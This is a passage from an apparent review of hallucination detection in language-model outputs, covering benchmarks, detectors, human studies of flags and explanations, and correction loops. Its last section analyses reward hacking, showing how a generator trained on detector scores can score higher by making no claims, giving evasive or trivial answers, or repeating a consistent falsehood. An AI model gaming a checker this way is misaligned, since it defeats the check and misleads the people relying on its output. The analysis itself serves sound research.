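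The finished benchmark has 1,405 summaries, and about 45% of them contain more than one error. To score a detector, GPT-4o receives the summary, the reference descriptions and the detector's descriptions, and matches those that object to the same fact. Suppose the reference for the clinic text lists two errors, "The source gives 214 patients, not 241" and "The source does not mention Leeds". A detector returns three descriptions:

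- The text gives 241 patients, but the source gives 214.
- The number of patients is too high.
- The text does not give the exact number of readmissions.

The first two match the same error, the one about 241, so they count as one match. The third matches nothing. Precision is 1 ÷ 3, recall is 1 ÷ 2 and F1 is 0.40. Counting repeats only once prevents a detector from raising its precision by rewording the same objection.

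To validate the judge, GPT-4o, human annotators did the same matching for four models' outputs on 140 summaries. Against their matches, the judge had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. Its false matches and missed matches nearly cancel out in the totals, so it would report about 97 matches for every 100 real ones. The judge is therefore accurate enough to compare models, although its mistakes could still account for a small difference between two of them.

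However, the matching rule requires the judge to match two descriptions if they identify the same fact as wrong, regardless of the reason they give. "The source gives 412 patients, not 241" would therefore count as correct. The main advantage claimed for descriptions is that they show what is wrong, but FINAL tests only whether a detector has identified the right fact. In that respect, it measures much the same thing as a span score, without the problem of boundaries.

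### What the models missed and wrongly flagged

The team tested four models from 2024. The table gives F1 for three ways of producing the descriptions.

| Model | List errors directly | Reason first, then list errors | Split into claims, then check each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

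The scores are directly comparable because they all come from the same summaries and judge. Claude and Gemini did better when they reasoned freely than when the text was split into claims, while the other two models scored about the same either way. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it suggested the added errors and also did the matching, but it still scored well below Claude. Current models would probably do better.

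Asking for a list of errors also improved yes-or-no verdicts. When the team counted a summary as inconsistent if the model listed at least one error, F1 was higher than when they asked the model directly whether the summary was consistent. Models asked directly were less likely to call a summary inconsistent and missed more of the inconsistent ones.

The errors that the models missed were most often true statements absent from the source. Such statements made up 102 of the 150 missed errors that the team examined for GPT-4o. To find out why, the team replaced the true details with similar false ones, such as another British city for London, and GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of the altered statements. A second attempt at the originals might have caught some of them too, but this is unlikely to explain such a high rate. GPT-4o appears to have accepted the originals because they matched facts it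 had learned in training. If the clinic were famous and really in Leeds, a model could pass "in Leeds" and flag "in York", although the source supports neither. Some users may want to allow true additions, but a detector that compares text with a source should not allow only those that match its training.

Two types of false alarm were especially common. Models failed to make simple deductions from the source, and they flagged omissions. One model flagged a summary of a space mission for leaving out that the mission was a major achievement, even though Peisakhovsky and colleagues had told the models to check only the facts in the summary. The free format may contribute to this problem, because a detector that has to copy the faulty words from the generated text can't report an omission directly, though it might mark a nearby phrase.

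FINAL does not compare descriptions with spans. Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark makes it difficult to compare language models with systems that return spans or question-answer pairs. Claude's score of 0.67 is not directly comparable with LettuceDetect's 0.59 on RAGTruth, because Claude's is calculated over errors and LettuceDetect's over characters in a different set of texts. A direct test would have one model produce both descriptions and spans for the same summaries and measure how many errors people could correctly identify from each.

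### Asking for a span and a reason together

A detector can both mark words and explain in writing what is wrong with them. Kasner and colleagues had six language models return a list in which each entry contains a reason, the faulty words and an error type, in that order. The three tasks were to check weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports against the data they describe, to find errors in translations, and to identify propaganda techniques in news articles.

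On 84 of the texts written from data, the team tested the models without asking for reasons. Llama 3.3's F1 against human markings rose from 0.20 to 0.22, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.25 to 0.24. This suggests that asking for a reason neither improves nor harms the models' choice of words to mark. Leaving out the detailed guidelines lowered the scores to 0.11 and 0.20, respectively.

Seven of the researchers then rated 216 of the models' entries from the data and propaganda tasks, without knowing which model had produced them. They judged 49.5% of the spans and 50.5% of the reasons correct. They also rated 108 spans marked by crowdworkers, who had passed a qualifying test that most applicants failed, and judged about 45% of them correct. The crowdworkers had done only the data task, so a fair comparison with the models would exclude the propaganda entries.

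| Data task only | Correct | Partly correct | Real problem, wrong type | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' spans | 52 | 14 | 13 | 26 | 3 |
| Models' reasons | 53 | 18 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| Crowdworkers' spans | 49 | 4 | 17 | 31 | 7 |

On this task, 48% of the models' spans and 45% of the crowdworkers' were correct, which is too close to show a difference. The shares rise to 73% and 65% when they include spans that identify a real problem but give the wrong error type or are only partly right. The sample included equal numbers of each error type, so rare types are overrepresented and the figures don't measure the models' ordinary precision. Each entry had only one rater.

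The reasons were about as reliable as the spans, and roughly half of them were not fully correct. Some were incomplete, and others got the data wrong. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error but explained that it agreed with the data. Asking for both a span and a reason helps in such cases, because a program can discard entries whose reason does not describe an error.

Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The crowdworkers did not have to write reasons for their annotations, which would have taken longer.

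### Marking words, then classifying the error

Another approach gives each job to a separate small model. HaluGate, which the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, describe in vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, checks answers against the data that a chatbot has retrieved with software tools:

1. A classifier skips requests that do not need checking, such as a request for a poem.
2. An encoder modelled on LettuceDetect marks spans in the answer, with a threshold of 0.8.
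3. An entailment model compares each span with the retrieved data. If the data contradict the span, HaluGate reports an error. If they neither support nor contradict it, HaluGate reports it as unverifiable. If they support it, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm.

For the clinic text, the intended result is "241: contradicted" and "in Leeds: unverifiable". The developers report a typical delay of 76 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for a GPT-4 judge.

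They had first tried to train a single encoder to both mark the hallucinated words and name the type of error, using five labels. Its F1 was 21.7%, compared with 59% for an encoder that only marks the words. The gap overstates how much worse the five-label encoder is at finding hallucinated words, because its score also depends on getting the type right. Still, 21.7% is too low to be useful, so it makes sense to separate the two tasks.

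The developers do not give a score for the complete system, but its upper limit can be estimated from the encoder's F1 of 59%. They write that the encoder misses nearly half of the hallucinations and that a third of its flags are false, which corresponds to a recall of about 53% and a precision of about 67%. The entailment model can only remove flags, so even if it removed every false one and kept every correct one, F1 would rise only to about 69%.

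The entailment model could also remove correct flags. It receives the span without the rest of the sentence, and "214" alone is not a claim that a source can support or contradict. In "The clinic treated twelve patients and readmitted 214", both numbers occur in the source, so the entailment model might accept them. Giving it the whole claim with the marked words would reduce this risk. HaluGate's labels also contain less information than a description, because "contradicted" does not give the correct number.

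### Linking each word to the source

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, add the missing evidence without generating any text. Their detector links each word of the output to a word in the source:

1. Replace one token of the generated text with a blank.
2. Run an encoder over the source and the generated text. This gives a list of numbers *m* for the blank and a list *d*ᵢ for each source token.
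3. Find the source token that is most similar to the blank, and use that similarity as the score:

> *c* = maxᵢ cos(*m*, *d*ᵢ)

4. If *c* is below 0.68, mark the token as hallucinated. In either case, link it to the source token found in the previous step.
5. Repeat for every token.

The idea is that a reader could guess a supported word from the source but not an invented one. During training, the detector blanks out whole phrases. Each phrase's score, *c*, is the sum of two similarities, one for the start of the phrase and one for the end, so it can be as high as 2. The loss is max(0, *c* − 0.8) for a hallucinated phrase and max(0, 1.4 − *c*) for a supported one. A phrase with a score of 1.2 adds 0.4 to the loss if it is hallucinated and 0.2 if it is supported. Training doesn't require anyone to label the links themselves.

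Yamada and Arase trained and tested all three detectors on the same parts of RAGTruth, so the scores can be compared directly. The scores are based on marked characters.

| Detector | Answers: precision | Answers: recall | Answers: F1 | Summaries: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source linking | 40.9 | 82.7 | 54.8 | 40.3 |
| LettuceDetect | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to write out the errors | 45.0 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 47.6 |

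Source linking found more of the errors in answers than LettuceDetect did, but nearly 60% of the text it marked contained no error. One of the researchers rated the links for 700 words. For supported words, 77% of the links led to the exact evidence or to a relevant sentence, which would help a reader check a long document.

The links are least useful for contradictions, where a reader needs them most. The detector found more than three quarters of the text that the source does not mention, but only 16% to 18% of the text that contradicts the source. Yamada and Arase suggest that a contradiction usually has a closely related passage in the source, which raises the similarity. Hiding the word under test adds to the problem. In "The clinic treated ___ patients in March", the best match in the source is "214", and the score is the same whether the hidden word was "214" or "241", provided that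 each number is a single token. The detector would therefore probably miss the error in "241", although it would probably flag "Leeds".

The detector sometimes flags a wrong word and links it to the source word it contradicts. In one answer, the source applies a law to employers with "four to fifteen" employees, and the answer gives "twenty or more". The detector linked "twenty" to "four" with a score of 0.47 and flagged it. In another, it linked "urged" to "oppose", which would have shown a reader the contradiction, but the score was 0.79, so it passed the word as supported. A second model that compared each linked pair could catch such cases, but it would add computation to a method that already runs the encoder separately for every token, while LettuceDetect needs one run for the whole text.

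## What readers and correction systems gain from a flag

Detector scores measure how well a detector finds errors, not whether the person or program that receives a flag then makes fewer mistakes. An editor can overlook a correct flag or believe a false one. To measure the effect of flags, researchers give people texts with known errors, with and without flags, and compare their decisions.

### Warnings and confidence labels

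The simplest aid is a warning on every answer, which needs no detector. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 chatbot answers each. Six were true, six contained subtle inventions and six contained obvious ones. Half of the participants also saw a notice that the answers might be inaccurate. The notice raised the share of subtle inventions that people rated as inaccurate from 25% to 32%, and of obvious ones from 48% to 57%. Ratings of the true answers did not fall. But two of the five possible ratings counted as "inaccurate", so choosing at random would have caught 40% of the subtle inventions, more than people caught even with the warning. The warning also did not make people less likely to share the false answers.

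A system that flags particular errors should help more, but it can also make people less careful. An early example is *HILL* (Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues, 2024), a chat window that highlights suspected errors in ChatGPT's answers, gives reasons and shows a confidence score. It finds these errors by prompting ChatGPT itself to act as a fact-checker. In a survey, 17 people said they were less critical of statements that HILL presented as facts than of ChatGPT's (3.8 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale). In a separate test on 128 questions, HILL flagged 24 of 38 wrong answers and 28 of 90 correct ones, so its users had little reason to be less critical. Leiser and colleagues recognise this danger but did not measure how HILL changes what people do.

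A much larger experiment suggests that people tend to accept such labels whether or not they are right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Most participants also saw a label of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct. On a five-point scale, a high-confidence label raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects are small, and participants rated a screenshot without being asked to check anything.

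### Highlighted passages

Highlights can save time by directing people to the parts of a text most likely to be wrong. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 participants each checked two long answers before passing them to an imaginary teammate, and could investigate only five points per answer. They checked one answer with a label of low, medium or high support beside every sentence, and the other with U-Lens, which marks doubtful words, phrases and relations, ranks them, explains each doubt and suggests how to check it.

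| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on sound content (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. Almost everything participants checked with U-Lens contained an error, so someone who called every checked item wrong would have been right about 97% of the time. Finding the errors was apparently easier than confirming them. U-Lens also combines so many features that the study can't show how much the explanations contributed.

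Although the marks saved time, six of the 18 participants worried that following them broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said of an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a detector of uncertain spans, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. That assumption is most dangerous with detectors that rely on repeated answers, because they miss falsehoods that stay the same across answers.

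Highlighting uncertain text does not reliably improve readers' decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, summarises an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice while solving logic problems and estimating numbers from images. Highlighting uncertain tokens, showing a disclaimer and only hinting at the answer each made people follow wrong advice less often in at least some settings. But none of these methods generally made people better at telling good advice from bad, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

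*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that readers preferred a display that colours every phrase by its factuality score. The researchers wrote the scores by hand, so the study does not show how people would cope with a real detector's mistakes. According to *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), researchers have not extensively studied how much wrong highlights mislead people.

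*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights that mark support instead of errors. A model tagged the facts in a question that its answer relied on. With these highlights, people with limited time recognised correct answers faster and more accurately, but they also accepted more of the wrong answers. Readers seem to trust an answer more when they can see its link to the source, even when the conclusion does not follow from it.

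### What happens when an explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest measurement of this risk in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false and all written by other people to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT, both, or a pair of explanations arguing for and against the claim. ChatGPT worked from the same passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

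| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), and much more accurate with either than without help (59%). They were faster with explanations, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages removed the time saving and did not significantly reduce the harm from wrong explanations. Showing arguments on both sides did reduce it, but made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right.

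These figures give a rough idea of how good a detector must be before its explanations are worth showing. If a share *q* of the explanations reach the right verdict, then

> accuracy with explanations = 0.87*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*)
>
> accuracy with passages = 0.79*q* + 0.54(1 − *q*)

Explanations are the best option when *q* is above about 70%, and they are better than no help when it is above 35%. Current models would often exceed both thresholds on a balanced set of claims. But when errors are rare, an editor who reads only flagged passages may find that most flags are false. The thresholds are approximate because each group had only 16 people. Readers might also learn to distrust a detector that is often wrong.

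Later studies had similar results. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI-generated answers against a PDF. Both retrieved passages and written explanations made them faster than the PDF alone, but the explanations made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the incorrect ones. The researchers consider passages a good compromise for simple checks and suggest that the full document may be better for complex ones. The review of AI advisors describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or when the explanation contradicted itself. In both studies, people received this help while deciding whether to accept an answer. An explanation of why a passage was flagged might instead lead an editor to change something that was right.

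That second kind of harm also occurs. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave people a language model's fact-checks of political headlines. The model correctly identified most of the false headlines, but Dolan (2025) reports in a news article on the study that the fact-checks did not consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones, and in some cases lowered trust in true headlines and raised belief in dubious ones.

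People may have some sense of when they are being misled. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, wrong labels from a language model misled crowdworkers, but the workers reported less confidence in the mistakes they made by relying on it. An interface could therefore send low-confidence decisions to a second person.

### Highlights and explanations compared directly

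*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing the two forms. Its 73 participants read English but little or no Spanish. Each saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, half of which contained errors serious enough to need review. They decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, then decided again with one of four kinds of help.

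| Help | Correct final decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every form except highlights significantly improved people's decisions. People corrected more mistakes with explanations than with highlights, but also made more new ones. The resulting 4.6-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance, although explanations did significantly better when Ki and colleagues weighted each decision by the participant's confidence.

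This is weak evidence about hallucinations in a text that the reader understands. The highlights were on Spanish words, so participants could see where an error was but not what it was, while the explanations were in English. Llama 3 70B wrote the explanations and a specialised translation checker produced the highlights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the form from the effect of the detector's quality. A fair test would present one detector's findings in both forms, in a language the participants can read. None of the studies described here does this for hallucinations.

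The best results came from help that included no verdict. The table listed questions about the English original and showed the answers from the original beside those from the translation. For the clinic text, a row could read "How many patients did the clinic treat in March? Source: 214. Text: 241." The reader sees the conflict and decides what it means. Retrieved passages have a similar advantage because they also provide evidence without a conclusion.

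### Passing a flag to an editing model

A program can also act on a flag without a person. A typical correction loop works like this:

1. The detector checks the text and returns spans, explanations or both.
2. An editing model receives the source, the text and the flags, with an instruction to fix the flagged errors and leave everything else unchanged.
3. The detector checks the new version.
4. If it still finds errors, the loop repeats. After a set number of attempts, the program deletes the claim or refers it to a person.

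An explanation can supply the correction to a correction system, as it does for a human reader, but a wrong explanation could introduce a new error. A marked span makes the result easier to check, because a program can compare the original and corrected text and reject any change outside the span. That restriction would be too strict for an error such as a swapped pair of numbers, where the fix may require changing unmarked words.

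DeFacto, the dataset later re-annotated for FINAL, was an early test of written feedback. For each faulty summary, people wrote an explanation of the error, an instruction for fixing it and a corrected version. In experiments with the dataset, models fine-tuned on this material could make summaries more faithful to their sources, while the large general models of the time did poorly without training. This shows that an editing model can learn from written feedback, but not that written feedback works better than marked words.

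A correction loop can help even when its detector is unreliable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checks each claim in an answer against passages from European heart guidelines and sends refuted claims for correction. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations. After correction, 32 final answers (1.7%) still had a genuine error. Only 45% to 51% of the claims the verifier refuted were real hallucinations, so around half of the corrections were unnecessary. The researchers conclude that the verifier, not the generator, now limits further improvement. False alarms matter less here than they do for a busy editor, because an unnecessary rewrite does little harm if the editing model keeps the claim correct.

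When an editor revises text until the same detector passes it, each faulty revision is another chance for an error to get through. If every version is faulty and the detector misses 10% of them, independently each time, the chance that one passes within three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A different detector for the final check would catch some of these errors.

### Detector scores as training rewards

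Developers can use the detector's scores as rewards to train the generator, in the kind of reinforcement learning already described for FaithLens, instead of correcting each text. The generator then learns to write text that scores higher, which may not be more accurate.

A simple reward shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each claim that passes the detector earns 1 point, each flagged claim loses *c* points, and leaving a claim out earns nothing. If the claim is true with probability *p*, and the detector has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the expected reward for including it is

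> *p*(1 − *f* − *cf*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r* − *cr*)

With 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, the best policy depends on the penalty:

| Penalty *c* | Claims worth including |
|---|---|
| 1 | Those more than 50% likely to be true |
| 5 | Those more than 92% likely to be true |
| 9 | None |

At a penalty of 9, false alarms cancel out the reward for even a certainly true claim, so the generator does best by making no claims. A weak detector instead trains the generator to guess, because with only 50% recall and a penalty of 1, every claim with any chance of being true is worth including.

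Rewarding the share of supported claims also favours short answers, as it does in FActScore. "The clinic treated patients in March" would get a perfect score, although it leaves out both numbers. In FACTS Grounding, disqualifying evasive responses lowered finished models' scores by only 1% to 5%, but a generator trained against such a judge could learn to give evasive responses much more often. Requiring a certain number of supported claims, as VeriScore does, reduces the incentive to say less, but a generator can still meet the target with true but trivial facts.

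Rewards based on repeated answers have a different flaw. If training rewards low semantic entropy, a generator that always says the clinic is in Leeds gets the best possible score, whether or not the clinic is there.
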